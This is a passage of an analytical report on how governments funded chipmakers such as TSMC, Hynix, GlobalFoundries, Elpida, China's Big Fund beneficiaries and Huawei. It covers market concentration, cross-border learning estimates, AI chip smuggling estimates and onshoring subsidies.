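| | What the state paid | What it owned | Still at the leading edge? | What the state controls now |
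|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | About $23 million of the first $48 million, plus a research institute | 48% | Yes | 6% of the shares, one board seat, and the law where most of the factories are |
| Samsung and Hynix (South Korea) | Cheap credit and public research, and a rescue of Hynix from 2001 | Much of Hynix, through banks | Yes, in memory | The law where the headquarters and main factories are |
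| GlobalFoundries (Abu Dhabi) | Roughly $20 billion | All of it from 2012 to 2021 | Left in 2018 | Most of the shares, but no factory on its own territory |
| Elpida (Japan) | About 30 billion yen in shares, plus loans | A minority stake | Until its bankruptcy in 2012 | The law where the main factory is |

Abu Dhabi spent far more on shares than the other governments and still owns most of GlobalFoundries, which can't make frontier AI chips. TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them, and the Taiwanese government has let its stake in the company shrink to 6%.

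### TSMC

Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring in foreign technology and pass it on to local firms. RCA, an American electronics company, licensed its chip process to ITRI and trained the institute's engineers. But ITRI was a laboratory with no commercial production, so it couldn't keep up with Intel. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, recorded in 2007, the founder of TSMC said the process was a generation behind the leaders when it arrived in 1975 and two and a half generations behind by 1987.

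Chang had run the chip business of Texas Instruments before he took over ITRI in 1985. Within weeks a minister, K.T. Li, asked him for a plan for a new chip company and gave him a few days to write it. Chang concluded that Taiwan was weak in research, circuit design, sales and patents, and that its one potential strength was manufacturing. A pure foundry, which makes only other companies' chips, would need to be good at manufacturing but could do without the other strengths.

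But such a foundry had almost no customers. Established chipmakers would send it work only when their own factories were full or when a product was losing money. At Texas Instruments, Chang had noticed that many designers wanted to start their own companies but couldn't raise the money for a factory, and he hoped they would leave their employers once someone else had built one. That didn't happen until about 1991. TSMC lost money in 1987 and 1990, and in between it relied mostly on big companies' overflow and unprofitable work.

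Taiwan's state development fund put up 48.3% of TSMC's first $48 million, according to TechInsights, a chip analysis firm. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, paid 27.5%, and the government pressed Taiwanese companies into providing the rest. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, recalled that no other significant investor was willing. Chip History calls Philips the largest investor, which is true only if the state is excluded. Two more rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million. Philips was also a customer and technical partner, and SemiWiki reports that it installed TSMC's first chief executive, so it had considerable influence over how the company ran despite holding a smaller stake than the state.

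Taiwan contributed more to TSMC than its founding stake. TSMC began production in a factory it leased from ITRI. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* reports that about 13,000 ITRI staff moved into industry between 1973 and 2008, and that the defence ministry assigned the institute some 400 conscripts a year, most of them graduates of leading universities. Tax law also helped, because Taiwan taxed employees' shares at face value, when the market value was sometimes over 50 times higher, and did not tax capital gains, as Howell (2003) explains in *Competing Programs*. Howell, a lawyer who had represented American chipmakers, reports much grumbling from competitors who couldn't match those pay packages.

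Taiwan also backed technologies that did less well. It made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the National Academies thought it far from clear that the modest results had justified the cost. TSMC is the best outcome of a policy that supported many technologies, so it is a poor guide to what a typical state-founded company achieves.

TSMC was a very profitable investment for Taiwan's government. The state's fund held 6.38% of the company in 2025, or about 1.65 billion shares. Focus Taiwan, a news service, reports earnings of NT$66.25 a share for that year, so the fund's share of the profit was about NT$110 billion ($3.5 billion), 150 times what the state contributed to the start-up money.

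The stake gives the government little say in how the company is run. The fund's representative has one of ten seats on the board, and TSMC classes seven of the other directors as independent. Five directors are American and four are Taiwanese. The government's power comes instead from having the factories on its territory. It can restrict exports, refuse permission for large investments abroad and decide which technology may go to China, and it could do all this without owning any shares. TSMC also depends on Dutch and American machines, so Taiwan shares this power with the Netherlands and the United States.

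### South Korea's memory makers

South Korea mostly used bank lending to steer private companies. In the 1970s the government controlled the main banks and directed cheap loans to industries it had chosen. Much of the money went through the chaebol, family-run conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. The economic plan for 1977 to 1981 included chips among the chosen industries. Income per head was then $459, about the same as Guatemala's (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*).

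The state also opened a research institute, ETRI, and paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. Much of the technology still came from abroad. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms from 1983 to 1985. American companies shared the most, while Japanese companies shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

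Memory prices swing sharply because factories take years to build and companies tend to order them at the same time. Samsung kept investing in the slump of 1985, while several American firms were giving up on DRAM memory, so it had new capacity when prices recovered. It could afford this because the conglomerate had other profits and easy access to loans. American trade policy probably helped as well. In 1986 the United States and Japan negotiated floor prices for DRAM (van de Gevel, 1996, *From Strategic Trade Policy to Strategic Alliances in the Global Semiconductor Industry*), which made it harder for Japanese firms to undercut a newcomer. Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker by the early 1990s, and it invested through later slumps too.

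After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, South Korea's government pressed the country's conglomerates to combine their weaker businesses. Hyundai's chip company took over LG's in 1999, along with heavy debt. Memory prices collapsed in 2001, and the company, now called Hynix, could not pay its debts. Its creditors included several banks that the state owned or had recently bailed out. The creditors made new loans and exchanged about 3 trillion won of debt (over $2 billion) for shares. Micron nearly bought Hynix's memory business in 2002, but Hynix's board rejected the deal.

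Foreign competitors called the rescue an illegal subsidy. The United States imposed a duty of about 44% on Hynix's memory chips in 2003, the European Union imposed one of about 35% the same year, and Japan followed with 27% in 2006. The legal dispute was over whether private banks had lent on the government's instructions. A World Trade Organization panel found that the United States had not shown this, but the organisation's appeals body overturned that finding in 2005. The duties hurt Hynix, but it could avoid the American one on chips made at its factory in Oregon. All three duties had ended by 2009.

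Hynix's creditors sold control of the company to SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, in February 2012, and it became SK Hynix. The rescue preserved one of the few makers of high-bandwidth memory, though the banks could not have intended this in 2001, because that kind of memory did not exist yet. The South Korean government's influence now comes mainly from a law that requires companies to get its approval before transferring designated core technologies abroad. American export law also covers high-bandwidth memory.

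### GlobalFoundries

In 2008 the American chipmaker AMD was short of money and wanted to stop running factories, while Abu Dhabi wanted industries that would outlast its oil. An Abu Dhabi state investment company, later part of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, paid AMD $700 million and put $1.4 billion into a new company, GlobalFoundries, which took over the factories. GlobalFoundries opened in March 2009, and by 2012 Abu Dhabi owned all of it.

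German taxpayers had already paid for some of what Abu Dhabi was buying. According to Howell, AMD's main factories were in Dresden, where the federal and state governments had reportedly given the company DM 800 million in subsidies, tax breaks and research money in the mid-1990s and guaranteed a DM 1 billion loan.

Abu Dhabi then tried to expand GlobalFoundries. It bought Chartered, a foundry in Singapore whose main owner was that country's state fund, for about $1.8 billion plus debts, and built a big factory in New York State. In 2015 it took over IBM's chip factories, which were losing so much money that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. By the time the company listed on the stock market in 2021, Abu Dhabi had put in roughly $20 billion.

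GlobalFoundries' technology still fell behind. The company dropped its own 14-nanometre process and licensed Samsung's in 2014. It then worked on its own 7-nanometre process, but in August 2018 it stopped and left the leading edge for good. AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC.

Mubadala had more than $200 billion in assets at the time, so it could have paid for another generation, but GlobalFoundries didn't sell enough wafers to justify it. Developing a process costs roughly the same however many wafers a foundry sells. GlobalFoundries had revenue of about $6 billion in 2018 and TSMC had about $34 billion, so the same development cost would have taken more than five times as large a share of GlobalFoundries' revenue. TSMC's capital spending that year, over $10 billion, was more than GlobalFoundries' entire revenue. The largest buyers of advanced chips had also chosen TSMC or Samsung,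 and had little reason to risk a product on a foundry that might be late.

Abu Dhabi wanted a return on its investment in GlobalFoundries, and the chief executive who took over in 2018 had to make the company profitable. A government that wanted frontier chips at any price might have kept funding their development. It isn't clear that this would have worked, since Intel had far more money and experience than GlobalFoundries and still fell behind TSMC in the same years.

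GlobalFoundries was worth about $25 billion on the stock market in 2021, so on paper Abu Dhabi had recovered its money after twelve years, with little profit. Abu Dhabi still held about four-fifths of the shares in 2024, so it could choose directors, sell the company and collect dividends. But the factories are in Germany, Singapore and the United States, and Abu Dhabi never built the one it had planned at home. In 2024 the US Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for unlicensed shipments to a Chinese company, and in the same month awarded it $1.5 billion to expand in New York and Vermont. Abu Dhabi has put its more recent AI money into data centres and AI companies.

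TSMC expected to spend close to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. At that rate, TSMC would take four or five months to spend as much as Abu Dhabi invested in GlobalFoundries over twelve years.

### Elpida

Elpida combined the memory businesses of NEC, Hitachi and later Mitsubishi Electric, three of the five firms in the VLSI Project. In *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance*, Suzuki (2025) argues that Japanese companies consolidated too late because they were reluctant to give up their factories or finance them on the scale competition required. When the government tried to pool their skills in national projects, the companies kept their best engineers in-house.

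In 2009, during the financial crisis, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen (about $300 million) of Elpida's preferred shares. It and other banks also lent the company around 100 billion yen. Elpida's technology was competitive, but memory prices fell again in 2011 while the yen was rising. A chip sold for one dollar brought in about 120 yen in 2007 but less than 80 in 2011, and most of Elpida's costs were in yen. In February 2012, the same month SK Telecom completed its purchase of Hynix, Elpida filed for bankruptcy with debts of about 448 billion yen.

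Hynix and Elpida both had state-backed rescues, but only Hynix survived. Its creditors converted far more debt into shares, memory prices recovered soon afterwards, and the Korean won was weak for much of the following decade. Elpida got less relief and had two years before the next slump. Luck seems to have mattered about as much as policy, so it is hard to judge either rescue by its result.

Micron bought Elpida in 2013 for about 200 billion yen, most of it payable in instalments. It kept Elpida's Hiroshima factory and now makes advanced memory there. By 2023 Japan had promised Micron up to about 240 billion yen in subsidies for that site, eight times what the Development Bank had paid for its shares in Elpida. Japan gets production, jobs and legal authority over the factory, but an American company decides what to make there and who gets it.

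### How much learning crosses borders

Governments often justify chip subsidies by arguing that a factory's costs fall as it gains experience (learning-by-doing), so a subsidy that helps it produce early could give it a lasting lead. The argument is weaker if foreign competitors learn from the same experience. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues tried to measure this learning in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), and have since revised the study considerably.

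The 2026 version uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they had paid foundries for wafers. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers that companies without factories bought worldwide, and leaves out memory. Goldberg and colleagues can see only prices and the country of the foundry, so they treat each country as a single supplier (TSMC for Taiwan, for instance) and infer costs from prices with a model of competition. Apart from wages, quality and similar factors, the cost of a wafer in the model is proportional to

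H^γ, with H = 1 + Y + αA + μW

where H is the supplier's experience. Y is the number of wafers it has already made with the same technology, A is what it has made with other technologies, and W is what foreign suppliers have made with the same technology. If γ is negative, costs fall with experience. The weights α and μ give the value of a wafer in A or W compared with one of the supplier's own in Y.

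The estimates are γ = −0.36, α = 0.18 and μ = 0.14. Each doubling of experience therefore cuts costs by 1 − 2^(−0.36), or about 22%. A supplier learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one, since 1/0.14 is about 7. But there are many more foreign wafers, so in total it may well learn more from the rest of the world than from its own production.

Suppose a leader has made a million wafers with some technology and a newcomer has made none. Leaving out other technologies, the newcomer starts with the equivalent of 140,000 wafers of experience from its rival's work, and its costs are about twice the leader's (0.14^(−0.36) ≈ 2.0). Once it has made 200,000 wafers itself, its costs are about 1.5 times the leader's.

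The evidence for this is a pattern in prices. Taiwan and Japan usually introduced a technology at a high price that then fell quickly. China and other followers started later, at lower prices that fell slowly. If the model excludes learning across borders and between technologies, the followers seem to learn very little, and the estimated gain from a doubling is only 4.5%. Including both kinds of learning raises the estimate to 22%. Goldberg and colleagues admit that government subsidies for the first years of production could also explain the low entry prices, but they think this less likely because all the followers show the same pattern.

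The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The 2024 version, with data only up to 2014, found learning "smaller than commonly believed". *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, puts the gain from a doubling at 44% and μ at just 0.05, which would mean that a supplier learns as much from one of its own wafers as from twenty foreign ones. All three versions find that learning crosses borders, but the value of μ is too uncertain to base a subsidy on.

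The model also estimates production subsidies indirectly, as any cost advantage over Taiwan that remains after accounting for the other factors. In the 2026 version, this gap ranges from 4.3% of costs in the United States to 6.8% in Japan, with South Korea at 6.6% and China at 6.3%. It could also reflect cheap land or better management. The ranking is also unstable, since Europe had the second-largest gap in the 2025 slides and the second-smallest a few months later.

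The study's historical findings are more solid. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The Asian economies that succeeded were all American allies, and American companies were willing to sell to them. Knowledge crosses borders when engineers change jobs, toolmakers serve several customers or a company grants a licence. Governments can obstruct all three.

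### How concentrated the industry has become

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

with shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms more weight. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

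With rounded revenue shares from around the start of 2026, the sums are:

| Market | Approximate shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM memory | Samsung 35, SK Hynix 33, Micron 23, others 9 | 1,225 + 1,089 + 529 + about 40 ≈ 2,900 |
| Foundries | TSMC 70, Samsung 7, SMIC 5, UMC 4, GlobalFoundries 4, others 10 | 4,900 + 49 + 25 + 16 + 16 + about 10 ≈ 5,000 |

The memory market is about as concentrated as a market with three or four equal firms, and the foundry market is about as concentrated as one with two equal firms. Shares change from quarter to quarter, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If TSMC's share were 65%, it alone would add 4,225 points to the foundry market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares.

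These markets are broader than the one for AI chips. If TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, the concentration index for that market is at least 8,100. Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, so the index for that market can't be much below 3,300, however they divide the sales.

Countries' market shares matter more for state control than firms' shares do. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix together have 68% of DRAM sales, so counting each country as one seller raises the concentration index for memory from 2,900 to about 5,200. The chip industry as a whole is far less concentrated. In Goldberg and colleagues' 2025 slides, its index by country never exceeds 2,750 over roughly the last two decades.

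### Subsidies or factory costs

If subsidies were the main cause of this concentration, the winners should be the companies that got the most help. But nearly everybody got help. Goldberg and colleagues counted 58 government policies for the chip industry between 2010 and 2022. For every $1,000 of annual GDP, South Korea announced $51 of support over the period and China $42. (Most of the Korean figure is a single package from 2021, and governments don't always spend what they announce.)

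Rising costs better explain the shrinking number of firms. Suppose each company has to spend F on a new generation of technology, and the whole market leaves M to cover such spending. The market can then support at most M/F companies. If F grows faster than M, some of them have to merge or give up.

Van de Gevel gives the cost of developing each generation of DRAM:

| Year | Generation | Development cost |
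|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 256K | $110 million |
| 1988 | 1M | $250 million |
| 1990 | 4M | $400 million |
| 1994 | 16M | $850 million |
| 1995 | 64M to 256M | $1 billion |

That is a ninefold rise in ten years. Companies could bear it for a time because sales grew about as fast as development costs. The world chip market went from $60 billion in 1991 to $144 billion in 1995. The market then took some fifteen years to double, while the price of a factory kept climbing, to around $20 billion now for a leading-edge one. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so in volume.

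ITRI also spun off UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, in 1980, seven years before TSMC. Both companies had the institute's engineers and technology, and the same generous tax rules. Yet UMC stopped competing to make the most advanced chips in 2018, the same year as GlobalFoundries. Government support can't explain why only TSMC kept up. Scale and TSMC's own choices explain more of the difference. Chang chose the pure foundry model from the start, while UMC also sold its own chips until the mid-1990s. TSMC also seems to give up short-term profit to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that its prices would be about 9% higher if it ignored what it learns from extra production. Chang had done the same at Texas Instruments in the 1960s, cutting prices every quarter even when the market didn't require it.

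Rescues keep a market less concentrated while they last. If Micron had bought Hynix's memory business in 2002, the DRAM market would have lost a major competitor a decade before it lost Elpida. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of squared market shares, in percent. When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Elpida and Micron each had around 12% of the DRAM market before Elpida's bankruptcy, so their merger added about 2 × 12 × 12 = 288 points. Japan's rescue of Elpida delayed that increase by about four years.

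Subsidies probably had more influence on where the surviving firms are. Without ITRI and the state's stake there would almost certainly be no TSMC, and without state-backed creditors Hynix would probably have closed or passed to Micron. Other companies might then have grown to a similar size elsewhere, since the same costs would still have favoured a few large producers. No one has quantified how much each cause contributed. Goldberg and colleagues are working on simulations of a subsidy race between two countries, which could show whether competing subsidies keep more producers in business.

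## Whether state money can end dependence on foreign suppliers

TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries could all buy the best foreign equipment while they were growing. China is trying to build a chip industry while foreign governments stop it from buying the most advanced machines, memory and AI chips. It has also spent more than most countries, so its record is the best evidence on how long a chokepoint lasts against a well-funded state. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a study by the staff of a US congressional commission, puts China's state-led investment in chips by 2024 at more than $150 billion, counting central and provincial support. That was roughly three times what the American CHIPS Act set aside for chip production.

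### China's chip funds

The best-known channel for this money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys shares in chip companies. Its first round raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 (Caixin Global, 2024), and its second raised 204.1 billion in 2019 (Asia Business Daily, *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure*). The third raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, with the finance ministry as the largest shareholder (Fortune, 2024). The three rounds total about 687 billion yuan, or $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate.

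TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes the fund's investments over three rounds. The first round backed 23 companies, including the foundry SMIC, the equipment maker Naura and the storage memory maker YMTC. The second put $1.5 billion into SMIC and bought 8.7% of CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM. The third has shifted from factories for older chips to equipment, packaging and AI chips. One of its flagship deals, with a maker of machines for stacking high-bandwidth memory, was worth 450 million yuan, or 0.13% of the round, so most of the round's effect is probably still to come.

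China missed its early goals by a wide margin. Blaugher and colleagues compare three of them with the results:

| Goal for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers provide 50% of the chips China uses | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Chinese suppliers provide 50% of its chipmaking equipment | 16% in late 2024 |
| China has over 14% of the world chip market | 11% of value added in 2022 |

These goals came from an advisory roadmap that assumed China was more competitive than it was, so missing them is a poor measure of its progress. In 2026, 13 Chinese chip executives set a new target of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). Blaugher and colleagues expected self-sufficiency to be about 30% at the end of 2025.

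Some of the spending failed outright. Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate that had helped found YMTC, defaulted on a bond in November 2020. At the time it owed more than 200 billion yuan, about as much as the whole second round of the Big Fund. A government-led group took control in 2022, according to Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*. That year an anti-corruption campaign centred on the Big Fund caught several of its executives. In May 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption and embezzlement, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, announced a 128-billion-yuan foundry and collapsed in 2020 without producing any chips.

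One success may have paid for all of this. CXMT listed on the stock market in July 2026, and in early August investors valued it at 3.68 trillion yuan ($545 billion), according to Chen (2026), in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*. At that price, a stake of 8.7% is worth about 320 billion yuan, over one and a half times the Big Fund's entire second round. (The stake may be slightly smaller since the listing.)

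CXMT had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. World DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, mostly because of higher prices, as the quantity shipped grew by only about 4% (박 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). CXMT's gross margin was almost 90%, which no memory maker can expect to keep. Elpida's history is a reason to wait for the next slump before judging the investment.

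The gains look more secure in older chips. Chinese firms' share of world capacity for logic chips at 28 nanometres and above rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that these factories can now run at full capacity, raise prices and make a profit. Their customers are mostly Chinese. SMIC earned 90.8% of its revenue in China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Hsiao sees the remaining gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and leading-edge manufacturing, which AI chips depend on.

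### Huawei's AI chips

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei, the share is only 6%.

Much of that output depends on foreign memory. Epoch's median estimate breaks down like this:

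| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from a Samsung stockpile or smugglers |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

A 950 counts as about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs provide the other 340,000. Chips with foreign memory therefore account for about 380,000 of the 880,000 total, or over two-fifths, while those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory account for only about 120,000, equal to half a percent of Nvidia's output.

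The stockpile exists because the American controls on memory came late. Chinese firms bought around 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei had also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. As a result, many of its 910C chips contain a Taiwanese processor as well as Korean memory.

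Huawei now depends on SMIC for most of its processors. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

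Workers began clearing land for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 three buildings were running with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. It would have roughly matched the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024, so by this measure Huawei was two years behind.

The gap between Horinger and the largest single site is growing. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but it also finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months. If that pace continues, Horinger will have about 2% of the record holder's capacity by then.

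The main obstacle for China is the supply of chips rather than electricity. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of computing equipment, while a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 chips gets about 1,200. China is good at building power stations and could make up the difference by building two and a half times as many, if it had enough chips to put in the data centres.

### The chips China still gets from abroad

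American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. China spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington began requiring a licence to sell them there in April 2025. Washington eased this restriction that July. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, capping sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

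By then China's own government was also restricting imports of the H20, which Washington had allowed again, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chip suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand, and cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. The restrictions leave Chinese AI developers with less compute now, but they supply Huawei with customers, which TSMC lacked in its first years and GlobalFoundries never had enough of.

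China also gets chips illegally. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) combines two calculations:

1. Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. These come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of them from a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch then discounted for allegations that may be false and scaled the total up for smuggling that nobody detected. The median is 530,000.
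2. Epoch also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the quantity each one seems to handle, and added an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips themselves. The median is 700,000.

The two calculations roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share a few cases and both rest on guesswork. The biggest guess is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch puts this at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst was 452,000, well inside Epoch's overall range.

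So smugglers had delivered about as much compute by the end of 2025 as Huawei would make in nine months of 2026. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Smuggling weakens Washington's control over its chips, but it doesn't make China independent of foreign suppliers. TSMC still makes the smuggled Nvidia chips, and buyers have to smuggle in replacements when they get old. Epoch's figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

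### The evidence that China is catching up

The best evidence comes from memory chips. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch uses, expects China's CXMT to increase its capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, but Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

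Over the same two years, though, the compute that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times Huawei's figure to about 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total compute:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China therefore halves the gap and removes most of its disadvantage in memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch estimates 12 to 18 million for 2030, which is at most 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

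Chinese equipment is improving too. It made up roughly 35% of the tools installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). YMTC is aiming for 70%, although its advanced memory still needs foreign tools (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). These averages can mislead, because a factory with 95% Chinese tools still stops if foreign suppliers won't service the other 5%.

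Huawei is also gaining customers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in the state-owned Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Nvidia has forecast no data-centre revenue from China, so some of the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counts probably arrived through other companies. DeepSeek reportedly plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, 2026, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*). That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

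Estimates of how close China is to replacing foreign chips depend heavily on the measure used. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to have about 13% of the world market for high-end AI accelerators in 2026, with 2.1 million chips. Zhang cites a Chinese think tank that measures the market by value and puts China's share of supply at only 6%. The share is lower still when measured by compute. Huawei compares better on memory speed. Per dollar, its 950DT may move data as fast as Nvidia's B300, which matters when running models for many users.

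According to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Releasing the chip earlier helps, but it doesn't add any memory or make SMIC's transistors smaller. Huawei hopes to get round the transistor problem by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A phone chip with partial stacking reached 54% higher density in 2026. Much of the machinery for joining the layers is outside American export controls, and Chinese firms are strong in packaging. But heat and defects are far worse problems in a large AI chip, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack one until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack denser layers.

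State money seems to be overcoming the memory chokepoint fairly quickly. Only three companies outside China make this kind of memory, but a Chinese company already made the ordinary kind, and much of the remaining work is adding factories and improving yields. Lithography is harder because ASML built its machines over decades with thousands of specialised suppliers, many of which China has to replace. Epoch doesn't expect a Chinese machine to fill the gap until after 2030. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast that China will meet 66% of its own demand for advanced chips by 2035. If that is right, the chokepoint will have lasted well over a decade after the controls of 2022.

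### Bringing production home

The United States, Japan and the European Union have an easier task, because their suppliers are allies and nobody refuses to sell them machines. They want leading-edge factories on their own soil, mainly in case a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan. The largest projects are:

| | Public money | What the state got | Production | AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | $6.6 billion in grants, up to $5 billion in loans, and tax credits | No shares, but limits on TSMC's expansion in China | 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, with 3-nanometre planned for 2027 | Yes |
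| Intel | $11.1 billion | About 10% of the shares, no board seat | Its most advanced process since 2025 | Mainly laptop and server processors |
| Rapidus (Japan) | 1.7 trillion yen committed by 2025, 2.9 trillion planned | Shares, with a planned veto over major decisions | Trial chips since 2025, with volume production planned for 2027 | Not yet |
| TSMC's joint venture in Dresden | €5 billion | Priority for European orders in a crisis | Planned for 2027, at 12 nanometres and above | No |

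The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. For TSMC, the credit could be worth several times the grant. In March 2025, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona without a new grant, bringing the total to $165 billion. Access to the American market may have influenced that decision more than the subsidy did.

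Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025. TSMC designed its first Arizona factory to make 20,000 wafers a month, which is close to what Nvidia needs. A wafer has room for about 60 of the large processors in these chips. If 70% of them work and each chip needs two, a wafer yields about 20 chips, so all of Nvidia's production for 2026 would need roughly 24,000 wafers a month. But Apple and AMD also use the factory, and it can't make Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which need a 3-nanometre process. The main remaining dependence is on packaging, most of which happens in Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near the Arizona factory and expects to open it in 2028.

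The US government got legal authority over factories on its own territory in return for the subsidy, so it can order them to fill defence contracts first, which it could not do in Taiwan. But TSMC still owns the manufacturing process, sets the prices and keeps its newest technology in Taiwan.

Intel is the only American company trying to compete with TSMC at the leading edge. In August 2025 the US government took new Intel shares in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. It also got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, so its clearest power is to discourage a sale. The stake doesn't bring Intel customers, and even Intel's own AI accelerator, Gaudi 3, is made by TSMC.

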